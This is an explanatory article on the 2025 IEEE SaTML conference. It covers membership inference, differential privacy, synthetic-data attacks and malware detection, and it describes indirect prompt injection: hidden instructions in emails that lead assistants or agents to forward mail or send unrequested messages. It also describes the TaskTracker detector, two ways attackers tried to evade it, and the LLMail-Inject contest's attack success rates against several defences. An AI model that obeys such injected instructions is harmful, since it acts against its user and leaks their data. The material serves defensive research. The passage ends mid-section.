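# SaTML 2025: the third IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning

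## What is SaTML and how was the 2025 conference organised?

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is an annual research conference about attacks on machine learning systems, defences against them, and the privacy and fairness of those systems. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes the conference's papers. The third edition took place at the University of Copenhagen on 9–11 April 2025, with a keynote each morning, talks on the accepted papers, and four competitions.

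A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by hand. To build a spam filter, for example, a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a collection of emails that people have already sorted. The result, called the model, then sorts new emails. This opens routes of attack that ordinary software lacks. An attacker who can add emails to the collection has some control over the filter, and one who can query the filter may learn things about those emails.

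*Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists the first edition in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 8–10 February 2023 and the second in Toronto on 9–11 April 2024. The third was held in Copenhagen in 2025, and IEEE scheduled the fourth for Munich on 23–25 March 2026.

### Why the field wanted its own conference

Research on these questions began well before SaTML, but it was split between two fields. Machine learning researchers sent their papers to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, their field's big general conferences, where attacks and defences were a small part of the programme. Security researchers sent theirs to meetings such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where machine learning was one target among many, alongside browsers, chips and networks. People interested in both met mostly at workshops such as AISec,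 which has run alongside a major security conference since 2008. However, a workshop paper usually counts for less in a research career than a full conference paper.

The two sides also tend to want different things from a paper. A security reviewer usually looks first for a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they are after. A machine learning reviewer is more likely to look for measurements on standard datasets and a comparison with earlier methods, so a good paper can satisfy one reviewer and disappoint the other. In its call for papers for the 2025 conference, IEEE listed "a unified, coherent scientific community" among the conference's aims, along with a better theoretical and practical understanding of machine learning's vulnerabilities.

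The call had nine topics: new attacks, new defences, secure and safe machine learning in practice, verification (proving or checking that a system behaves as intended), system security, privacy, forensic analysis, fairness and interpretability, and the curation of trustworthy data. The host's notice, University of Copenhagen's *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*, had the same list without system security. Neither list includes language models, which come up in the 2025 call only as tools that authors might use. IEEE left them out of the 2026 topics as well. I would not read much into their absence, since "novel attacks on machine learning" covers an attack on a chatbot, but any move toward language models has to show up in the papers rather than the topic lists.

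### From submission to decision

IEEE invited three types of paper. Research papers, which present new work, evidence or ideas, could have up to 12 pages of main text, with unlimited space for references and appendices. Systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers, which either organise a research area or present strong evidence for or against a long-held belief in it, had the same limit. Position papers, which address broader matters such as open challenges or effects on society, had to be 5 to 12 pages long. Titles of SoK papers had to begin with "SoK:" and those of position papers with "Position:".

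The conference's rules drew on both security and machine learning. SoK papers come from security, where the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has invited them since 2010. SaTML adapted its rule on language models from the 2024 call for papers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The rule encouraged authors to use any suitable tool, including language models, but they had to describe their methods thoroughly, explain the language model's role where it was integral to the method, and take responsibility for everything in the paper, including the figures.

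The submission deadline was extended to 27 September 2024. Reviewing was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers were not told each other's names. Authors left their names and institutions off the paper and cited their own earlier work in the third person, but IEEE let them post preprints and give talks about their work. On the last day in Copenhagen, the organisers introduced 17 paper talks in their feed of short posts, IEEE's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). Going by the preprint links there, at least 7 of those papers were public before the decisions came out, so a reviewer could have looked up who wrote them.

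If another conference had rejected a paper, its authors had to attach the reviews from the most recent rejection, anonymised but otherwise unedited, and explain how they had dealt with them. If they tried to avoid this, for example by changing the title and little else, the program chairs could reject the paper without further consideration.

Each submission first went to two reviewers. If the chairs concluded from those two reviews that the paper had no path to acceptance, they rejected it without assigning more reviewers. These rejections went out on 31 October, about five weeks after the deadline. IEEE gave the reviewers' workload as the reason for rejecting papers early. An unusual paper with two unsympathetic reviewers may never reach a third, but early rejection let authors submit their work elsewhere six weeks sooner.

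The remaining papers went through a discussion phase from 21 November to 5 December, when authors and reviewers could exchange anonymous messages and authors could revise their papers in response to criticism. Many conferences allow authors only a single written reply to their reviews. IEEE asked authors to focus on factual errors in the reviews and on the reviewers' specific questions, and allowed new results that helped settle an open point.

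Decisions followed on 12 December. The reviewers judged relevance, novelty, quality of execution and presentation, and a paper could meet one of these ends:

- **Accept**, sometimes on condition of minor changes, which a "shepherd" from the committee oversaw.
- **Major revision**, for a limited number of papers. The authors received a detailed list of what to change and a limited time to do it, and marked their changes in an appendix. The same reviewers then accepted or rejected the new version. Authors could also withdraw.
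- **Reject.**

Authors had a month to deliver the final version of an accepted paper, which IEEE then published online with free access. At least one author per paper had to present the work in Copenhagen, though IEEE allowed exceptions for visa problems. The printed proceedings, *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025), have 1,026 pages in two volumes.

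### Attacks on what a model does

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the classic case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph, none by more than a small fixed limit, so that the model mislabels it. To a person, the new picture looks the same as the old one.

How hard this is depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with *white-box* access can use the model's internals to calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel increases the model's error, change every pixel slightly in the direction that does, and repeat. An attacker with *black-box* access sees only the model's outputs, so they have to probe it with many queries or build the attack on their own model and hope it also works on the target. The small budget for changes is a convention that suits images. A malware author trying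 to evade a detector can change a file as much as they like, as long as the program still works.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model so that the model later misbehaves. A *backdoor* is poisoning that a chosen trigger activates. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker to a training set and label them as speed limit signs. The trained model may pass routine tests because it reads ordinary stop signs correctly, and fail only when the sticker is present. This research usually targets neural networks, but IEEE's feed also has Lorenzo Cazzaro's talk on poisoning decision trees, which are much simpler models.

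### Attacks on the people in the data

*Membership inference* is an attempt to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's files, just knowing that a patient's record was included reveals a diagnosis. The attack is possible because models often fit their training records a little better than new ones, so an unusually confident output suggests that the record was in the training data.

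The usual measure is the *true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate*, which is the share of members an attacker finds while wrongly labelling no more than a set share of non-members as members. With 1,000 members, 1,000 non-members and a false positive rate fixed at 10%, the attacker may mislabel 100 non-members. Guessing at this rate also finds about 100 members, so about half of those labelled as members are members. An attack with a true positive rate of 20% finds 200 members with the same 100 errors, which raises that share to two-thirds.

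Accuracy alone would hide much of this. The second attack classifies 1,100 of the 2,000 records correctly, or 55%, which sounds barely better than guessing. An attack that finds only 50 members and wrongly accuses one non-member has an even lower accuracy, about 52%, but is far worse for those 50 people because the attacker can be nearly certain about each of them. The even split between members and non-members also makes the attack look more effective. With 100,000 non-members instead of 1,000, a 10% false positive rate would produce 10,000 wrong accusations alongside only 200 correct ones.

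*Differential privacy* is the main defence with a proof behind it: a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation releases. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether one person is included, and let M be a computation with some randomness in it, typically added noise. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every set S of possible outputs,

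Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that the output looks almost the same with or without that person. δ is a small allowance for failure.

To connect the definition to the measure above, let S be all the outputs that would lead an attacker to accuse this person. Then the probability on the left is the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate. With δ at zero and a false positive rate of 10%, an ε of 0.1 caps the true positive rate at about 11%, hardly better than guessing. Our attack, with a true positive rate of 20%, needs e^ε to be at least 2, so ε must be at least 0.69. Researchers also use this limit to audit software that is supposed to be private. If an attack reliably does better than the promised ε allows, the software or the proof contains an error. At an ε of 8, which people do use when training models, the formula alone rules out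 almost nothing, although real attacks usually do much worse than it permits.

The meaning of an ε depends on what counts as "one person's data", since protecting a single message is much easier than protecting everything a user ever wrote. Privacy loss also adds up over repeated releases. By the simplest rule, two releases with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 2, which is a weaker guarantee. It is easy to make mistakes in this tally, and IEEE's feed from Copenhagen includes a talk on the common ones.

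*Synthetic data* consists of artificial records drawn from a model fitted to real ones, often to protect the people in the real data. One common method starts from marginals, which are counts over a few columns at a time, such as how many people of each age live in each postcode. A program then generates new rows that match those counts. The rows need not belong to real people, but the counts came from real people, and a rare combination of values can still appear in the synthetic data. At the conference in Copenhagen, Steven Golob presented an attack on this kind of data. Adding differentially private noise to the counts limits the leak but makes the data less accurate.

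### Attacks through what a language model reads

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the user wants help with as one long sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from other content. An attacker can exploit this through *indirect prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model may follow those instructions against the user's wishes, and the user may never see them. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get a message in front of it.

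The damage depends on what the model can do. An *agent* is a language model that can act through tools, for example by searching files or sending email. A poisoned web page can make a plain chatbot give the user a bad summary, but it could make an agent with access to an inbox forward the emails in it to a stranger.

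## What did the keynotes and accepted papers cover?

On 10 April, the second morning, Kamalika Chaudhuri gave a keynote on measuring privacy and memorization. The AdvML-Frontiers workshop's *Speaker Details* page describes her as a computer science professor at the University of California San Diego and a researcher at Meta. Her earlier paper *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), written with Casey Meehan and other colleagues, illustrates the problem. They gave an image model only the background of a training photo and checked whether its output revealed the object in front. A correct guess is weak evidence of memorization by itself, since water in the background makes a boat likely in any photo. They therefore repeated the test on a second model that had not been trained on the photo, and counted a correct guess as memorization only if the second model got it wrong.

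The next morning's speaker was Matt Turek of DARPA, the US military's research agency, where he had run programmes on explaining AI systems' decisions and detecting manipulated media. SaTML (2025) announced that he would discuss the path toward trustworthy AI and the question "Should you trust artificial intelligence?"

The conference grouped the papers into 14 sessions. The fourth covered AI risks, hardware and memory, and the next three covered membership inference, detection, and unlearning (removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model). Sessions on distributed privacy and machine perception followed on the second afternoon. The last day covered fairness, robustness, private learning, malware and covert messaging, and differential privacy.

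Many of these talks were not about language models. Rasmus Pagh presented a way to publish a running count without exposing the people in it, and Luke Bauer presented a way to hide messages in generated images. Blaine Hoak showed evidence that vision models rely on texture where a person would look at shape. Natasa Krco argued that attempts to reduce a model's bias can be arbitrary. Daryna Oliynyk, Rudolf Mayer and Andreas Rauber wrote a paper on model stealing, the attempt to build an approximate copy of someone else's model, and examined what makes it succeed. The programme also had papers on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a language model's safety training.

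### Testing membership inference on language models

The best paper award went to a critique of membership inference research, according to Imperial College London, where most of the paper's authors work. In the paper, *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted at least ten new attacks on language models in 2024, most with good reported results, and asked whether the tests behind those results were sound.

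The standard test is to train a model on a random part of a dataset and see whether the attack can tell that part from the rest. Training a large language model just for this costs too much, so researchers used models that companies had already released and guessed what was in the training data. They used text that was online before the model's training cutoff, such as older Wikipedia articles, as members, and later text from the same source as non-members.

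However, old and new texts differ whether or not a model was trained on them. To measure how much, Meeus and colleagues built a classifier that uses only a text's word counts, and no language model, to guess whether the text is a member. They trained it on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The table compares its AUC with those of published attacks that did use the language model. AUC is the chance that a method gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

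| Dataset | Published attack | Word counts alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| BookMIA (copyrighted books) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | 0.86 | at least 0.97 |
| arXiv (research papers) | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On Wikipedia, the classifier relied mostly on the years mentioned in articles, since an article about an event in 2023 is unlikely to be in training data from 2022. On Project Gutenberg, a library of free ebooks, it used the site's boilerplate text, which had changed over time. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book only lowered the AUC to 0.89, partly because the more recently uploaded books contained fewer slurs. The Gutenberg and arXiv datasets came from Meeus's own earlier work.

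The published attacks may still have detected some memorization, but nobody can tell how much from these datasets. Meeus and colleagues therefore also used the Pile, a public text collection with a random split into training and test data. Pythia, a family of open models, learned only from the training part. Word counts barely distinguished the two parts, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. On a lightly filtered version of the same split, they ran the older attacks and five of the new ones against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). None of the attacks did significantly better than guessing.

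These results don't show that language models memorize nothing. One difficulty is that the Pile's training and held-out data share a lot of text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in the training data, and for GitHub code the figure is 76.9%. A "non-member" whose text is mostly in the training data is hard to tell from a member. Researchers can delete the overlapping texts, but the remaining ones are then unusual, so word counts can again help distinguish them from members. With strict filtering, the AUC of word counts on the GitHub code rose to 0.86. The authors also suggest planting random sequences in the training data and fine-tuning a finished model on a small random sample, where the tester knows exactly what went in.

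Later work has mostly supported the critique. In *G-Drift MIA* (2026), Ranjan, Grover and colleagues still describe existing attacks as often only marginally better than guessing when members and non-members come from the same distribution. The closest to a reply is *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), for which Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained many models of up to a billion parameters for comparison. Their attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings.

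### Membership inference as evidence in court

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no membership inference attack, however good it becomes, can help a newspaper convince a judge that a company trained a model on its ordinary articles. The organisers' post about the membership inference session fits this position paper but doesn't name it.

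The judge would need to know the false positive rate, or how often the attack would indicate that the company had used the article when it had not. Estimating it would require training the model many times without the article and running the attack on each copy. The newspaper doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and training even one copy would be prohibitively expensive.

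The usual substitute is to run the attack on other articles that the model cannot have seen. Besides the problem with dates, this measures the false positive rate across other articles rather than across training runs without the newspaper's article. Zhang and colleagues construct a case where the model happens to do unusually well on the newspaper's article in half of those runs, but does badly on every other unseen article. Checking the other articles suggests a false positive rate of zero, when the true rate is 50%.

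The newspaper could instead compare the article with its own unpublished drafts. But a finished article differs from a draft in quality, and publication also changes the rest of the web. In the authors' example, J.K. Rowling draws her hero's name at random and could equally well have drawn "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the books would still assign the text a much higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne", because so many people have written about Harry Potter.

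The two critiques disagree about a third approach. Meeus and colleagues had suggested comparing texts from just before and just after the end of the training data, where the language should hardly differ. They tried this with arXiv papers from the months on either side of February 2023, the cutoff date of the open model OpenLLaMA, and simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues object that a cutoff date only tells us how recent the newest text in the training data is. If the developer had downloaded arXiv a year earlier, none of the papers from just before the cutoff would be in the training data. The method is also little help to a newspaper whose articles are from 2015. These objections seem right for a court case, but they matter less to a researcher who only wants a cleaner test of an attack.

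What does work, according to Zhang and colleagues, is randomness that the owner adds before publication. The newspaper draws an identifier at random from a large set X and hides it in the web page's code. Later it ranks all the identifiers in X by how likely the model finds them. If the model's training had nothing to do with the newspaper's draw, then the ranking doesn't depend on it either. At most k identifiers can be in the top k places, so

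false positive rate ≤ k / |X|,

where |X| is the number of identifiers. With 1,000 identifiers, an accusation based on first place has at most a 0.1% chance of arising by luck. The identifier has to be meaningless, since people might otherwise repeat it elsewhere and the model could learn it from them.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. An owner can watermark text by slightly favouring certain words, and tests can detect the effect in a model even when only 5% of its training text carries the watermark. Or the owner can get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Identifiers and watermarks only protect text that carried them before the company collected it, so owners of older work can rely only on reproduction. Calculating the false positive rate for reproduction requires defining which other continuations of the prompt were plausible, and Zhang and colleagues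 leave that definition open.

The argument does not apply to privacy audits where the tester trains the model, because the tester can retrain it without a given record.

### Synthetic data and its counts

Programs that generate synthetic tables are usually small, so attackers can run them as often as they like. In *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) attacked three differentially private generators: MST, PrivBayes and Private-GSD. All three work by preserving marginals or similar statistics from the real data.

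The authors had described an early version of the attack a few months before, in which the attacker has to know which generator produced the data and needs a sample of records from the wider population. The basic idea comes from DOMIAS, an older attack that compares how common the target's values are in the synthetic data and in the population. If 1 person in 10,000 is an 80-year-old in a certain postcode, but 3 in 10,000 synthetic rows describe such a person, this suggests that someone like that was in the real data. The comparison stops working when there are many columns, because nearly every full record is unique. An attacker who knows the generator can work out which small groups of columns it probably counted and compare only those.

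The authors report that their attack, MAMA-MIA, recovers information more accurately than other leading attacks and is orders of magnitude faster. The approach won the first SNAKE competition, a contest in attacking synthetic data, in November 2023.

These results are consistent with the mathematics of differential privacy. In the earlier paper, *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes*, Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) traced the leak to setting ε too high. A hospital that advertises its synthetic records as differentially private without giving the ε tells patients very little about their risk. MIDST, one of the conference's competitions, tested attacks on a different family of generators.

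### Malware detectors and car sensors

Behavioural malware detectors watch what a program does when it runs, such as which files it opens, instead of inspecting its code. Yigitcan Kaya argued that the machine learning versions are, in SaTML's summary of the talk, "fragile and far from solved". Researchers usually train and test these detectors on recordings from a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious programs. Kaya and his co-authors also had recordings from people's actual computers. Detectors that scored over 90% in the usual tests could be expected to score about 20% on these recordings, and training on such recordings raised this only to about 50%.

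Programs behave differently on a busy personal computer than in an empty sandbox, and some malware does nothing when it detects a sandbox. A detector can also learn quirks of the sandbox that have nothing to do with malware, much as the word counts above picked up dates. The researchers also blame wrong labels in the data. Their results suggest that it is better to train on recordings from real computers, though these are harder to get because somebody has to collect them from users.

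Alexandra Arzberger presented Hi-ALPS, a benchmark for object detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Self-driving cars use these detectors to find vehicles and pedestrians in the resulting cloud of points. If an adversarial example fools a detector, it is hard to know whether the detector was weak or the attack unusually strong. Hi-ALPS therefore applies increasingly demanding changes to the points and records the highest level each detector withstands. None of the six detectors Arzberger and her co-authors tested withstood every level, although the changes were small enough that people could still recognise the objects. The benchmark edits the recorded points directly, whereas an attacker at the roadside has much less control over what the sensor picks up, so the results don't directly measure the risk of an attack in traffic.

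### Detecting injected instructions inside a language model

An assistant that summarises email reads text from strangers, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection. Scanning that text for instructions is difficult because they take many forms and plenty of innocent text contains them too. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) instead looks at how the language model reacts to the text. CISPA, a German security research centre, lists *Get my drift?* (2025) as a paper at the conference.

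Their method, TaskTracker, uses the model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes while processing text. It works as follows:

1. Give the model only the user's task and record the activations at the last word.
2. Give it the task together with the outside text and record them again.
3. Subtract the first set from the second.
4. Pass the difference to a simple linear classifier, which decides whether the text contained an instruction that the model noticed.

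The paper calls such a change "task drift", whether the instructions that cause it are harmless or malicious. The reasoning comes from a common rule in ordinary computer security that no part of memory should hold data and run as a program at the same time.

The researchers built over 500,000 examples by inserting requests into paragraphs from sources such as Wikipedia. The classifier's training examples contained only ordinary requests, such as trivia questions, while the test examples included jailbreaks, malicious questions and coding tasks. On six open models from 2023 and 2024, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.99 at the best layer. At the first layer tested, the AUC was only 0.62 to 0.83.

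The classifier might only be detecting a change of topic, so the authors also inserted questions about the same paragraph that the user had asked about. The AUC still reached 0.999. The figures for this test are identical, layer by layer, to those for a separate test with translation requests, so one set may be a copying error. A harder test, which is more convincing, used clean texts that contained the same questions as the poisoned ones but as natural prose, such as "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". The AUC fell to about 0.6 in two early layers but was 0.99 or higher in the later ones, so the classifier can apparently use those later layers to distinguish between mentioning a question and asking it.

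TaskTracker also outperformed two existing detectors on the authors' own test set, with an AUC of 0.996 against 0.988 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard. On a private collection of about 13,000 harder examples, with long documents, other languages and encoded text, TaskTracker scored 0.934 and Prompt Guard 0.728. Prompt Shields, which Microsoft had trained on similar data, scored 0.959. After retraining on such data, TaskTracker scored 0.989. Most of the authors work at Microsoft.

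Despite these AUCs, the detector might raise too many false alarms for daily use. If one email in 10,000 contained an injection and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean emails, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack. AUC doesn't show how many attacks the detector would still catch if it were set to raise far fewer false alarms.

Some harmless texts are also harder to classify than others. The researchers had a model summarise real chatbot conversations, which are full of instructions meant for somebody else. For the model Mixtral, the change in activations, measured as a distance, averaged 0.55 on clean text, 1.57 on text with an injection and 1.15 on the conversations. With a prompt that firmly instructed the model to ignore any instructions in the conversation, the average for the conversations fell to 0.54. This suggests that the method responds to what the model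 takes as an instruction, and that a carelessly written application would produce many false alarms.

The distance was about the same whether or not the model went on to obey the injected instruction. TaskTracker can therefore flag an attack before it does any damage, but it also flags attacks that would have failed. It needs white-box access, so a company that rents a model can't run it without the provider's help. The authors also don't know exactly what the activations represent.

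Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two attacks that someone who knew about the detector might use to evade it. One presented the injected instruction as a step in the user's own task, and the other asked the model to lie about it. Both produced distances close to those of ordinary injections. Two handwritten attempts are a weak test because an attacker can try thousands of variations automatically. The authors also suspect that a very long injection could dilute the signal. They included TaskTracker among the defences that others could attack in LLMail-Inject, a public contest at the conference.

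## What did the four competitions test, and what did they find?

The LLMail-Inject contest ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. Participants played an attacker who emails a user of a language model assistant. The assistant reads the user's inbox and can send mail, and the attacker wins if the assistant sends an email the user never asked for. Microsoft ran the contest with researchers from ETH Zurich and ISTA, an Austrian institute.

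### How LLMail-Inject worked

Each level of the contest combined a scenario, a language model and a defence. There were four scenarios:

1. The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which is the attacker's.
2. The user asks for a summary of the ten latest emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
3. The user asks about a project, and a search program picks the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email has to be among them.
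4. The search works as in the third scenario, but the assistant also has to send the attacker a profit forecast from another email in the inbox.

In the first three scenarios, the assistant only had to send a fixed word to a fixed address. The two models were Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to prioritize the developer's and user's instructions over text from elsewhere.

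There were five defences:

- Spotlighting marks the text of the emails, for example by replacing every space with a random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.
- Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial classifier, looks for injections in the text itself.
- TaskTracker looks for them in the model's activations.
- The judge is a second language model that reads the emails and decides whether they contain an injection.
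- The last defence was all of the above at once.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main round had 40 levels, one for each combination of four scenarios, two models and five defences. One defence, spotlighting, only tries to stop the model from obeying injected instructions. Three of the others are detectors, so an attack on those levels had to work and go undetected.

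The organisers told participants how each defence worked and, after every attempt, which steps had succeeded. They withheld the assistant's standing instructions, the exact name of its email tool and its replies. The eventual winner would have liked to read the replies. A real attacker could read them by first testing an attack on their own account, so in this respect the contest was harder than a real attack.

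The prize pool was $10,000. A level was worth fewer points the more teams solved it. The first team to solve a level got 0.85 points if no other team solved it, but about 0.2 if ten teams did. Later teams got up to a quarter less than the first.

According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, published in March 2025, 621 participants in 224 teams made 370,724 submissions. The top two teams solved 36 levels each. One person competing as TH3L053R5, who was often among the first to solve a level, won first place, and five people from the security company Trend Micro took second.

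Abdelnabi and colleagues give different totals, mainly because they include a follow-up round. That round added 218 people and 90,916 submissions, for a total of 839 participants and 461,640 submissions. Teams often sent the same text more than once, so the submissions contain 208,095 distinct messages. However, Abdelnabi and colleagues count 292 teams in the main round alone, while Microsoft counts 224, and neither source explains the difference.

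### How well the defences held

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the main round succeeded. In these roughly 3,000 cases, the assistant sent the right email and no detector flagged the attack. In another 21,400, it sent the right email but a detector flagged the attack, so the detectors caught about seven in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attacks that avoided detection were also less effective at getting the assistant to use its email tool, which it did in only 4% of those submissions, compared with 19% of the flagged ones.

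The 1% figure makes the assistant look safer than it was, because teams could send hundreds of variations without penalty. Abdelnabi and colleagues also calculated the share of teams attempting a level that eventually solved it. The first column of the table shows this share for the fourth scenario with GPT-4o-mini. The second shows the average number of submissions before a team's first success, across all scenarios. For the third, the researchers reran the detectors on the 25,323 main-round submissions in which the assistant had used its email tool.

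| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success | Attacks caught in the rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| Judge | 32% | 506 | 99% |
| All together | 17% | – | – |

The judge caught nearly all of the collected attacks, yet about a third of the teams got past it, since a team only needs one email to get through. A high detection rate on a fixed collection of attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how a defence will do against someone who can keep trying. The judge also takes a lot of compute, because a second language model has to read the emails.

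The contest was a much harder test of TaskTracker than the two handwritten evasion attempts in its original paper. TaskTracker did better than Prompt Shields, but 44% of the teams beat it. Versions built on newer models caught 88% and 95% of the attacks in the rerun, though no attacker in the main round had tried to evade those versions.

Some of the apparent protection may have come from the assistant working badly. When Phi-3 had to read ten emails with spotlighting, almost no attack succeeded, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't process the altered text properly. They consider GPT-4o-mini the more realistic test of spotlighting because it remained useful. Surprisingly, attackers had the least success against GPT-4o-mini in the first scenario, which had only two emails, possibly because the model's training to ignore outside instructions works less well in long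 texts.

The follow-up round, Re:LLMail-Inject, ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025 and was still open during the conference. It had 24 levels, based on the two summary scenarios. Microsoft updated the detectors, strengthened the assistant's instructions and blocked messages that resembled earlier successes. Nobody solved the GPT-4o-mini levels that combined all the defences. That is encouraging, but because the organisers made several changes at once, it is unclear which of them helped.

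After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks, without adapting them, on models that had not been part of it. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and about 23% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. Meta SecAlign, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injections, failed 32% of the time, though it had failed less than 5% of the time on older tests. Those tests mostly use a few fixed templates, so a model can do well on them and still be easy to fool. More recently, the researchers had GPT-5.4 generate 500 new attacks from patterns in the successful ones, and 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

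Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a larger competition at NeurIPS 2025, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. Over 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded, compared with less than 1% in LLMail-Inject. The lower rate doesn't mean that LLMail-Inject's models were harder to fool, because Zou's competition had no separate defences around the models. If we ignore the detectors in LLMail-Inject, its assistant sent the email the attacker wanted in 6.6% of submissions. The tasks also differed, as LLMail-Inject had only one kind of forbidden action while Zou's agents worked in 44 settings. In both competitions, attackers who kept trying usually found something that worked. Nearly all of Zou's agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

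### MIDST and synthetic bank records

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, organised MIDST to test membership inference on synthetic tables made by diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives real records with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To create a synthetic record, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Developers of these models have often judged privacy by how close the synthetic records are to real ones, which is a much weaker test than an attack.

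*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were each trained on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. For each model, participants received a list of transactions, exactly half of which had been in the training data, and had to estimate how likely each one was to have been in it.

The competition had four tracks. Participants had the model and its synthetic data in the two white-box tracks, but only the synthetic data in the two black-box tracks. One track of each type used a single table of transactions, and the other used linked tables, which added the bank's other records, such as loans and credit cards.

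Participants could develop their attacks on 30 models per generator for which the organisers had published the answers. Another 20 models determined the live scoreboard, and a final 20 decided the ranking, so tuning an attack to the scoreboard was not enough to win. Participants did not have to train the models themselves. Vector Institute's *Announcing the Winners of the MIDST Challenge!* reports that training all 450 took about 1,500 hours of GPU time.

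The score was the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, so guessing would score 10%. The organisers received over 700 submissions from 71 participants. Tartan Federer, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, won every track.

| Track | Winner | Runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, linked tables | 35% | none clearly above guessing |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
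| Black-box, linked tables | 23% | 20% |

With equal numbers of members and non-members, 82% of an attacker's accusations are correct at a score of 46%, compared with 71% at a score of 25% and 50% for guessing. A bank that publishes synthetic data would usually keep the model private, so the black-box scores are closer to the practical risk. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, a generator that allows a score of 46% must have an ε of at least about 1.5.

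The winning team first tried SecMI, an attack that works well on image generators, but on tables it did little better than guessing. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* that a simpler method worked better. The attacker adds noise to a record, has the model predict the noise, and measures the error, which tends to be smaller for records from the training data. The result depends heavily on the noise. Among 1,000 random choices, some gave a fairly good attack and others were no better than guessing, and a real attacker has no way to know which choices work.

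The team therefore used many noise samples. For the single-table generator TabDDPM, they measured the error for 300 noise samples at 7 noise levels, or 2,100 numbers per record. They then used the models with published answers to train a small neural network to turn these numbers into a membership score. In their own white-box tests on TabDDPM, at a false positive rate of 10%, they identified at most 25% of the members with a single random noise sample, up to 36% with the best of 1,000 samples, and 45% with the network. For the black-box tracks, they trained their own diffusion model on the synthetic data and measured its errors instead.

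The organisers don't know why scores were lower for linked tables. The records to classify came from the transactions table in every track, so an attacker could have ignored the other tables and expected roughly the same score. Most participants attacked TabDDPM rather than TabSyn, the other single-table generator, so TabSyn may be safer or people may just have studied it less. The scores only show how much information these attacks could extract, and a better attack might extract more.

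### The document competition

The fourth competition was most likely *Inference Attacks Against Document VQA*. IEEE described the second competition session as "inference, documents, and malware". MIDST was the inference competition and the Android contest below was the malware one, so the fourth was about documents. It would have targeted models that answer questions about scanned documents, such as invoices. An attack could reveal, for example, whose invoices were in a model's training data. It is unclear how the entrants did.

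### Detecting Android malware under attack

In the Robust Android Malware Detection competition, participants built the defences and the organisers' software attacked them. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues at the University of Cagliari ran it as part of ELSA, a European research network on safe AI. They were concerned that attackers can evade malware detectors with small changes to an app, and that detectors get worse as apps evolve, so people have to keep collecting and labelling new examples.

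The competition had three tracks:

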